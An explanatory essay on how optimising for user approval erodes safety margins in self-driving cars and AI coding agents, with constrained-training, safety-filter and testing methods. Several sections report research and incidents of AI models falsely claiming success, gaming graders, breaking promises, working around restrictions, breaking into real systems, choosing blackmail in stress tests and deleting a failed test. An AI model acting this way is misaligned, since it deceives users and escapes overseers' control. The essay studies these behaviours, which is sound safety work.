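Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and more experienced people did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. A newcomer checks each action in advance and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

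There is a good case for this reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Giving more freedom to an agent that makes fewer mistakes may not reduce the safety margin, just as a car with better sensors may be able to follow more closely without added risk.

But interruptions are an imperfect replacement for approvals. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the figures as showing that agents had gained freedom without users intervening much more. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Some users therefore interrupt out of impatience, as some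 drivers do when they take over from an automated car. Interruptions also help only if they come before the agent finishes. A user can stop an hour of misguided editing partway through, but may not have time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

Some of the pattern may arise because heavy users trusted the agent more from the beginning, rather than because they gained experience. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

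Most of what agents do is also low-stakes. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built and classed only 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People seemed to watch the harder work less. They had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made all these classifications from the context of each action, without access to the wider system the agent was part of.

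Users' settings files show the same preference for fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Each new exception is small and looks sensible, and probably few people go back to check what all their exceptions allow together.

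### Were the prompts protecting anyone?

These users may not have given up much, because the prompts offered less protection than they appeared to. People approved 97 percent of the prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless, but the same people rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic tested the approval prompts more directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

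Auto mode, which automatically reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked only six that auto mode let through, so using both would have blocked 89.6 percent.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, partly because users didn't want interruptions. This is the closest counterpart among agents to the hypothetical car with the shorter headway, but the change users wanted seems to have improved safety. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

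The evidence has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The people in the flagged sessions may have differed in more than their choice of mode. Anthropic also sells the product, and its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Most importantly, the comparison is with people who barely read the prompts. A user who read them carefully would lose some protection by switching to auto mode, since it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

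The prompts fit Rasmussen's argument that people under pressure wear down an excessive safety margin in unpredictable ways. At Gusto, a payroll company that has since adopted auto mode, engineers tired of the prompts had been moving toward bypassing the checks entirely.

### Training on thumbs-up

Training on user approval can also change the agent itself. The best-known case in a released model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI's early assessment was that users' ratings had probably amplified the model's flattery. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

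Before release, OpenAI tried the model with users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had relied on much the same signal, so these measures were poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. Staff had been discussing flattery as a risk for some time, but none of the tests that could block the release measured it.

OpenAI noticed the flattery caused by its GPT‑4o update by the end of the first weekend. Flattery can appear in any conversation, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had instead made an agent skip a backup that matters in only one task out of 10,000, a weekend of user feedback would probably have looked excellent.

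Flattering a user is also different from skipping a safeguard. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment closer to agent work in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it.

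After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book. An honest report of failure is part of an agent's safety margin, because a traveler who hears about the error still has time to book another way. Training on the ratings taught the model not to give that warning, and the ratings came in before any traveler could have reached the airport.

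Average results can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and colleagues tested a scenario in which users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't change.

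The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better, but in the booking scenario the agent then tried to discourage users from booking instead of falsely claiming success.

The same training made Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behave much worse, so the result isn't limited to one small model. The main limitation is that a language model played all the users, and in the booking scenario all of them gave ratings that the trained model could exploit. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on real people's judgments led models to convince those people that wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update five months later is a milder sign of the same problem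 among real users.

### When the grader isn't the user

Developers also train agents with automated graders, which score each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. These scores can differ from user approval, because code can pass every test without doing what the user wanted, or delight the user even though it would fail the tests.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whom a model follows when the two conflict. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. To change what a version believed about its grader, they trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred coding style A and that users preferred style B, where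 neither style is better. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure compares the two copies:

grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the users, and about zero if it ignores both. For the coding styles, Højmark and colleagues used an odds-based version, which works better when a style is very common or very rare. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew in the grader's favor as training went on. The same happened when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

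Next, Højmark and colleagues replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In one copy, the documents had taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

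| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This drift would be hard to see in normal use. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

But the experiment doesn't show that pleasing users makes agents reckless, because users were among those the model learned to override. It supports the worry about user preference only where the grader's scores come from users' ratings, or where the grader and users both reward a finished task without checking how the agent finished it. The 9 percent figure is somewhat encouraging, since it suggests that rewarding honesty can produce it, at least while the model expects grading. The gap also grew less in two of the four main coding tests, where its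 growth was less certain, and the versions tested weren't the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Working around a restriction

Agents have also crossed limits in real work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts such cases into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Mostly, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping to ask. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal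 evaluations.

Nobody has shown that user preference caused these actions. Many took place in evaluations, with no customer to please. Training that rewards finished tasks would explain them at least as well, whether the reward came from users or from an automated grader.

A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and to a tendency to misread evidence that the targets were real. It found no single root cause for the misreading, which had generally become less common from one released model to the next and didn't increase during training.

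Anthropic also built an exercise that no agent could solve within the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The rate fell between versions, which is the opposite of drift, but 30 percent is still concerning.

In a 2025 stress test, Anthropic put models under similar pressure by giving them goals they could reach only by causing harm. The models consistently chose harm over failure, though they generally preferred an ethical route when one was open. In a follow-up published in summer 2026, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios but also new failures, including altered records and a hidden code change.

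Such tests may make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, whether accurately or not, changed the results substantially.

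Records of ordinary work avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 percent of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. In sessions from Transluce, the research organization that ran the study, the rates were only 0.1 percent and zero, so the rates seem to depend heavily on the models, tasks or users.

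The deleted test resembles the false booking confirmations, because in both cases the user received good news instead of a warning. But session records can't show whether the agent learned to do this from users' approval, a grader's approval or something else.

### Harm that users notice and harm they don't

The basic incentive is the same for software agents as in driving. As in driving, people other than the user bear part of the risk, such as customers whose records the agent handles.

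Users of software agents may put more pressure on safety margins than passengers do. Most passengers in simulators chose gentler driving than their own, perhaps partly because speed and closeness are unpleasant in themselves. A programmer feels no such discomfort when an agent runs a risky command.

The comparison fails for harm that is obvious and reversible. Users notice a deleted database at once because whatever depended on it stops working. They can often find the responsible command in a log, and they have good reason to rate the session badly or tighten their settings. If there is a backup, they can also undo the damage, unlike after a serious crash. Optimizing for user approval could therefore make agents more careful about deletions.

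A leaked secret gives users no such signal. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it. Otherwise, the user might have seen only a finished task and a working link, and given it a thumbs-up. If a stranger found the report six months later, the company might never connect the leak to that task, and the good rating would stay in the training data.

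## Which constraints protect a safety margin from user preference?

Anthropic's auto mode blocked the upload to a public site whether or not the user would have liked the result. A hard constraint likewise sets a limit that the system may not cross, however much users would prefer the result. Developers can build the constraint into the training goal or place it outside the model, where it checks each action before the car or agent carries it out. In either case, user preference can still influence the numbers that define the limit.

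### Three ways to combine preference and safety

Suppose a company can choose among four driving styles, and knows both how much riders like each one and how often it crashes:

| Style | Preference score | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and jerky | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious and smooth | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 6 | 1.5 |
| Bold | 12 | 3 |

The simplest design is a weighted sum:

score = preference − w × crashes

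If w is 6, the moderate style scores highest at −3, ahead of the smooth cautious style (−4) and the bold one (−6). Now suppose the company expands to a city where people are in more of a hurry, and every preference score doubles. The bold style then scores highest, with 6 points to the moderate style's 3, and the crash rate doubles even though w hasn't changed. In a weighted sum with a fixed w, a large enough gain in preference can outweigh an increase in crashes.

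Engineers have long used weighted sums to trade safety against performance. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) tunes a driving controller using a score equal to weighted speed minus the weighted rate of safety violations. The user chooses both weights, and the formula allows a safety weight of zero.

The second design is constrained optimization, which maximizes average preference while keeping average crashes at or below a limit. With a limit of 1.8, the best solution is to drive moderately on 80 percent of trips and boldly on 20 percent. Doubling every preference score doesn't change this solution.

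To find it, developers can use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and maximize

average preference − λ × (average crashes − limit)

This has the form of a weighted sum, but λ changes during training. It rises while crashes exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, though never below zero. In the example, λ settles at 4, where the moderate and bold styles are equally attractive. After the preference scores double, it settles at 8, so the penalty for a crash doubles too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the same formula for language models, with helpfulness in place of preference and harmfulness in place of crashes.

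The weakness of this design is that behavior tends to settle at the limit, because training can still gain preference by using any unused part of the allowance. The constrained car crashes 1.8 times per million trips, more than the 1.5 that the weighted sum produced in the first city. A limit on the average also doesn't control where the bold trips happen. If they are all in one neighborhood, its residents face a rate of 3 while the company truthfully reports 1.8.

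The third design is a strict priority order. It chooses the lowest crash rate first and uses preference only to break ties. In both cities, the smooth cautious style and the jerky one have the same crash rate, so it picks the smooth one, which users prefer.

| Design | Crashes per million trips | After preferences double |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average limit of 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
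| Strict priority order | 1 | 1 |

The priority order is the safest on paper, but exact ties are rare in practice. If the jerky style crashed 0.99 times per million trips instead of 1, it would win, however much riders hated it. A car that never left the garage would beat them both. A workable version has to treat every style below some crash rate as equally safe and let preference choose among those. With a threshold of 1.5, that means the moderate style. This rules out the occasional bold trips that an average limit allows, but the car again ends up at the edge of what the rule permits. (DriveDPO's scoring is a partial version of this design, because it multiplies the other scores by the one for avoiding collisions.)

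### Separate feedback on safety

Companies rarely know the crash rate of each behavior, so they may have to learn what counts as harmful from people's judgments. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this for language models by training one model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of harm. It compares an adjustable weight on harm, λ, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest fixed weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the adjustable one.

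*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this method doesn't guarantee that the finished model will respect the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor replaces the average limit with a requirement that the model be safe with high confidence. Another constrains the whole distribution of harm, which makes it harder for many harmless outputs to mask a few terrible ones.

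Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, tested separate feedback on driving. Their method, PreSa, uses short recordings of behavior. People mark which of two recordings does the task better and, separately, whether each one is safe. PreSa then fits the task preferences as closely as it can, subject to

average probability of matching the safety labels ≥ δ

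This probability is high when training has made the behavior in safe recordings more likely than the behavior in an average recording, and the behavior in unsafe recordings less likely. A Lagrange multiplier again balances the two goals.

In the test with real human feedback, a simulated car had to cross an intersection or make a U-turn as quickly as possible without a collision. Evaluators who didn't know which method produced each drive judged 85 percent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77 percent for a model that learned only from people's overall preferences and 63 percent for a version of Safe RLHF. PreSa's drives were also the best at completing the task, so the separate safety labels didn't make the car less useful.

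However, each percentage is based on about 60 drives, so PreSa's lead over the model with overall preferences is roughly five drives and could be due to chance. Unsafe driving was also common enough in this simulator for people to see and label, unlike a danger that occurs once in a million trips.

Raising the threshold δ makes the system safer, but the amount of reward lost depends on the task. In a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where 1 is the limit, and reduced the task reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. In a task with a rolling ball, the same change reduced the safety cost from 1.94 to 0.09 but almost halved the reward. PreSa still exceeded the limit in 3 of the 17 tasks in the main results, so including a constraint in the training goal doesn't ensure that the trained system satisfies it.

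The labels can cause excess caution. Gong and colleagues also tried a single label that marked a recording as good only if it was both safe and preferred. In another driving simulator, cars trained with this label stayed well within the safety limit but earned almost no reward.

### A following distance with a proof

Instead of learning what is dangerous, a company can calculate it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules of the road into formulas. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Their first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and it leads to a minimum following distance:

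minimum distance = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of one's own car and v₂ that of the car ahead. The formula imagines that the car ahead suddenly brakes at b₂. One's own car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b₁. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. (If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.)

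Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s². One's own car covers 12.75 meters before it brakes and reaches 26 m/s, while the car ahead needs 39.1 meters to stop. The rest depends on how hard one's own car is assumed to brake:

| Assumed braking of one's own car | Its braking distance | Minimum distance | Time headway |
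|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 84.5 m | 58.2 m | 2.3 s |
| 6 m/s² | 56.3 m | 30.0 m | 1.2 s |

If the gap becomes too short, the car must brake at b₁ or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so will never hit the one ahead, as long as the assumptions hold.

The company can therefore halve the following distance without breaking the rule. If riders find 58 meters too cautious, an engineer can argue that the car can brake at 6 m/s², and the software will pass every check at 30 meters. That may be reasonable for a car with good brakes on a dry road. But suppose the company has also tuned the braking for riders' comfort, so that the car actually brakes at 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes as hard as the formula allows, the automated car will hit it at about 54 km/h.

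*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, defines b₁ as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. With this definition, riders who like gentle braking get a longer gap, so their preference protects the margin. The danger comes from calculating the gap for harder braking than the car actually uses.

User preference can also influence the other assumptions. If the company assumed that the car ahead would brake at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the 58-meter gap would shrink to 45 meters. A car that prepared for the vehicle ahead to stop instantly would need 97 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness and argue that regulators should set them.

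Others want the parameters to reflect how people drive. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as adjustable to what each society expects. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, estimates them from the recorded motion of nearby vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. This makes sense for prediction, which has to match what drivers actually do. But if a company set its own car's minimum distance this way, the car would reproduce local drivers' misjudgments about time and danger.

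*Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) describes a planner with a maximum allowable risk, calibrated on real driving. Raising that maximum makes the car faster and more aggressive, so the safety limit becomes a way to set driving style.

RSS also leaves out some hazards. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that road and weather conditions can endanger cars even when they all follow the rules, for instance if the car behind reaches a patch of ice that the car ahead missed. RSS is also designed only to keep a car from causing a crash. It generally holds the rear driver responsible for a rear-end collision, so the formula doesn't account for the danger that a short gap and hard braking create for the person behind.

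### Letting users choose above a floor

Setting a minimum lets riders have different safety margins without letting any margin become too small. In *PEDRA*, Tian and Shi built a system that learns a driver's preferred space in front, behind and on both sides from up to 15 minutes of simulated driving. The front margin can't shrink below the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance. The minimum is 1 meter behind the car and, on each side, 0.8 meters or a quarter of the lane width, whichever is larger.

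They tested profiles from three drivers on the 220 difficult routes of Bench2Drive:

| Version | Collisions per route | Share of time in violation of RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.38 | 22.9% |
| Risk-tolerant profile | 0.32 | 15.5% |
| Moderate profile | 0.27 | 11.9% |
| Cautious profile | 0.26 | 3.1% |

Every profile was safer than the original planner, so personalization and safety can improve together. But safety still depended heavily on the profile. On 44 routes where the original planner had consistently crashed, the car crashed on 85 percent with the risk-tolerant profile and 53 percent with the cautious one.

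A floor on the safety margin protects people only if it also governs what the car does. The risk-tolerant car spent 15.5 percent of its time below the RSS distance, which wouldn't have happened if the floor had worked as a hard constraint. Some of those violations may come from other vehicles cutting in, but the design could also explain them. Tian and Shi apply the floor to the margin that the system aims for. When another vehicle enters that margin, the car blends its original command with a safer one in proportion to the threat, so under a mild threat it mostly follows the original command.

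In *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires*, Lim, Kim and Kim (2026) made the user's preference the constraint. Users answer a questionnaire about how much distance they want in situations such as a large vehicle changing lanes ahead. The planner then maximizes speed while keeping those distances.

In simulated traffic with 15-meter gaps between vehicles, the car stayed within the preferred distances 100 percent of the time, compared with 52 and 57 percent for two planners that ignored them. To do this, it almost never overtook, which held its speed to 12.5 m/s, compared with more than 16 for the others. With 25-meter gaps, it drove at nearly the same speed as the others. This protects a cautious rider's preferences well, because no gain in speed can override them. The only limit on a bold rider's preferences is a requirement to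 avoid collisions, and Lim and colleagues don't report how close the car came to one.

### Checking each action as it happens

A runtime safety filter guards against bad decisions whatever caused them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes its three parts. A fallback policy can keep the car safe, for example by braking to a stop. A monitor predicts whether the fallback would still work after the next proposed action. If it wouldn't, an intervention replaces the action. If the fallback works when the car starts, it will therefore always remain available, even if the car's main software has learned to drive recklessly because riders liked it.

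The guarantee depends on the filter's picture of the world. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this with a simulated race car whose driving software often crashed on unfamiliar tracks. The filter limited how quickly the car could use up its clearance, meaning the space left between the car and the edge of the track if it began an emergency stop:

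clearance after the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × clearance now

A conservative version set γ to 0.08, so the car could use at most 8 percent of its remaining clearance in each step. A permissive version allowed 55 percent. A third version moved between these values, becoming more cautious when the track looked unfamiliar to the driving software. Each version drove 60 laps with normal grip and 60 on a slippery track that the filter still treated as normal:

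| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Average lap, normal grip | Crashes, slippery track |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 |
| Conservative | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 |
| Adjusted to familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 |

A company that tested only with normal grip would conclude that the permissive filter was a second faster and just as safe, and under those conditions it would be right. The conservative filter's extra clearance helps only when an assumption fails, so anyone trying to please users could easily justify cutting it.

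The adjustable filter seems to avoid the trade-off, but it couldn't detect the loss of grip. It worked because the sharp corners where grip mattered most were also unfamiliar. It would presumably help much less on a familiar commute that had iced over. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a filter needs up-to-date measurements with known errors, corrections the vehicle can carry out, and a fallback for when its calculations fail.

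Developers have good reason to keep the safeguard separate from the model they keep retraining. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, started with a driving model that crashed or left the road in 244 of 1,708 simulated city scenarios. They left the model unchanged and added a correction that switches on only when the car seems to be heading for trouble it can still escape. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 117 of those 244 scenarios and in 99.1 percent of the scenarios that were already safe.

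Retraining the whole model on the same kind of dangerous scenarios fixed almost as many, but it made the car unsafe in 593 scenarios it had previously handled well. The retrained model was unsafe in 726 scenarios in total, compared with 140 for the corrected model. Even training aimed at safety can therefore unintentionally damage safe behavior.

The correction can speed the car up as well as slow it down. In one scenario, a vehicle pulled out from the side and the car escaped by speeding up slightly, which a rule that only lets software brake would not have allowed. The correction still failed to repair more than half of the unsafe scenarios, partly because it relies on learned estimates of which ones the car can escape.

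### Safeguards that people can switch off

Drivers may turn off a safety filter that feels clumsy, so a filter sometimes protects people only if drivers like using it. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that took over at the last possible moment, a second with a filter that made smaller corrections earlier, and a third without a filter.

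The early filter was active for 30 percent of the session, compared with 20 percent for the last-moment filter, but it changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs by much less. People were more satisfied with it than with the last-moment filter or no filter, and it was at least as safe as the last-moment filter. People who used it also felt about as much in control as those without help. Here, responding to preference improved how the safeguard worked without loosening its limits. However, the participants used it for only ten minutes and were learning to race, so they may have welcomed help that would annoy them on a daily commute.

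Intelligent speed assistance raises the same problem on ordinary roads. It reads the speed limit from signs or a map and warns the driver, pushes back through the accelerator or reduces the car's speed. The European Union has required it in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator harder or switch it off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car.

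The override is useful because the system may misread a sign or use an old map, and a driver may occasionally need to accelerate out of danger. But it also leaves the driver free to compensate, which is Hedlund's fourth condition.

A stricter system prevents more speeding while it is on, but more people will turn it off. Suppose a strict version prevents 30 percent of speeding crashes among drivers who use it, and 40 percent of drivers leave it on. If those drivers would otherwise have speeding crashes at the average rate, it prevents 12 percent of speeding crashes overall. A milder version that prevents 15 percent of speeding crashes among its users, and that 90 percent of drivers leave on, would prevent 13.5 percent.

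The people who switch off the strict version are probably not average drivers. If the 40 percent who keep it on cause only a fifth of speeding crashes, it prevents just 6 percent. *Vision Zero* (2019), which proposes a version of RSS to assist human drivers, expects most drivers to accept mild interventions. It would let the few who want full control shut the system off and accept more risk. But those few may be the drivers it would help most, and the people around them haven't agreed to the added risk.

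Even a speed limiter that nobody overrides only prevents driving above the posted limit. It doesn't keep a car from following too closely, and the posted limit may be far too fast in fog. Some drivers may also treat the limit as a target, as Tarko's Indiana data suggested.

### What an agent isn't allowed to do

For software agents, the firmest constraint is a missing permission. If the server doesn't allow the agent's account to delete a customer database, the agent can't delete it, no matter what users approved of during training. An instruction to be careful with the database is much weaker, because the same training that rewards finished tasks can teach the agent to ignore it.

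Withholding a permission entirely is too blunt when an agent sometimes needs to take the action. The system can instead require a person to confirm any irreversible action, regardless of the agent's ratings. But people quickly tire of approving requests, as they did with Claude Code's prompts, so this works only if requests are rare enough that people still read them.

Work on safety filters suggests a way to make confirmations rarer. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies these filters to generative AI and notes that a weak fallback forces the filter to intervene often. If an agent's only fallback is to stop and ask, it has to stop before every deletion. If deleted files instead stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, the agent can delete most things without asking, because a person can undo mistakes. Users get fewer interruptions and a larger safety margin. This doesn't work for sent emails or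 leaked passwords, which nobody can take back, so the agent should ask for confirmation before actions that risk these outcomes.

Agents can also learn to operate right at a limit. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $100 without approval, and users give better ratings when it doesn't interrupt them. The agent may learn to split a $150 purchase into two. A cap on total daily spending would stop that trick. Rules also don't cover actions their authors didn't think of. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file might overwrite it with a blank one. Claude has already worked around restrictions in real use, so designers should expect agents to find such gaps.

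Finally, the limits can erode when users save exceptions, as many Claude Code users have done. A saved exception lasts until someone deletes it, whereas speed assistance that a driver turns off comes back on at the next trip. Exceptions for irreversible actions could similarly expire at the end of each session. Users would find this mildly annoying, and a company that optimized for their ratings would be tempted to remove the expiry.

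## Which tests would reveal an eroding margin before accidents do?

A company that loosens a limit to please its users should find out within weeks how the change affected safety. Accidents are far too rare to show the effect that quickly, but more frequent events can, provided the company compares the right versions and hasn't tuned its software to the measurements themselves.

### Why accident counts come too late

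Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. If the true rate were exactly one, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.00000001)^n. The company has to drive until that chance falls to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00000001) ≈ 300 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this formula to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result is 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a single death during the test would raise the required distance from 300 million miles to about 474 million. The task also gets harder as cars get safer, because there are fewer deaths to count.

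Even a perfect record of that length shows only that the cars beat a benchmark. To find out whether a new version is worse than the old one, the company has to compare two crash rates, r₁ and r₂:

trips per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. In the earlier two-style example, preference training raised the rate from 1.5 to 1.98 crashes per million trips (1.983 before rounding). With rates per million trips, the formula gives

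7.85 × 3.483 / 0.483² ≈ 117 million trips per version

If a trip averages 5 miles, that is nearly 600 million miles for each version, more than twice what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. While the company collected the data, the new version would cause about 57 extra crashes.

### Counting something more common

Surrogate safety measures can reveal a change much sooner than crash counts. If near misses happen on one trip in 100 and rise in the same proportion as crashes, the same formula gives about 18,000 trips per version. Headway can reveal a change even sooner because it can be measured on every trip with a vehicle ahead. If average headway per trip has a standard deviation of half a second, about 390 trips per version would be enough to detect a drop of a tenth of a second.

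Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure of collision risk is valid everywhere. Ordinary time to collision suits one car following another. At intersections, where paths cross, researchers need a two-dimensional version. For pedestrians and cyclists, they often use post-encroachment time, the seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. This can be calculated only after the encounter, so it can't be used to trigger a car's brakes, but it can be used in a release test.

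Hard braking, meaning deceleration beyond a set threshold, is the easiest measure to collect because a phone or a wheel-speed sensor can record it. But it is ambiguous in a car tuned for comfort. A car that follows closely and brakes gently may have fewer hard stops than a cautious one until it has to brake very hard.

A stricter definition of a near miss makes near misses more like crashes, but also rarer. One dataset from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. That is fewer than four near-crashes per crash, so counting near-crashes instead of crashes wouldn't save much time.

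### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than most of the data, such as a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In traffic, the analyst picks a threshold h, such as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each near miss fell. A crash is a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds. If h is low enough, the shortfalls approximately follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution, which gives

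chance that a near miss is a crash = (1 + ξh/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ reflects the typical size of a shortfall, and ξ controls how quickly larger ones become rare. The analyst estimates both from the near misses, so the method needs no crash records. Unfortunately, the result is very sensitive to ξ. With h at 1.5 seconds and σ at 0.4:

| ξ | Near misses that are crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | about 1 in 250 |
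| −0.20 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.25 | about 1 in 66,000 |
| −0.27 | none |

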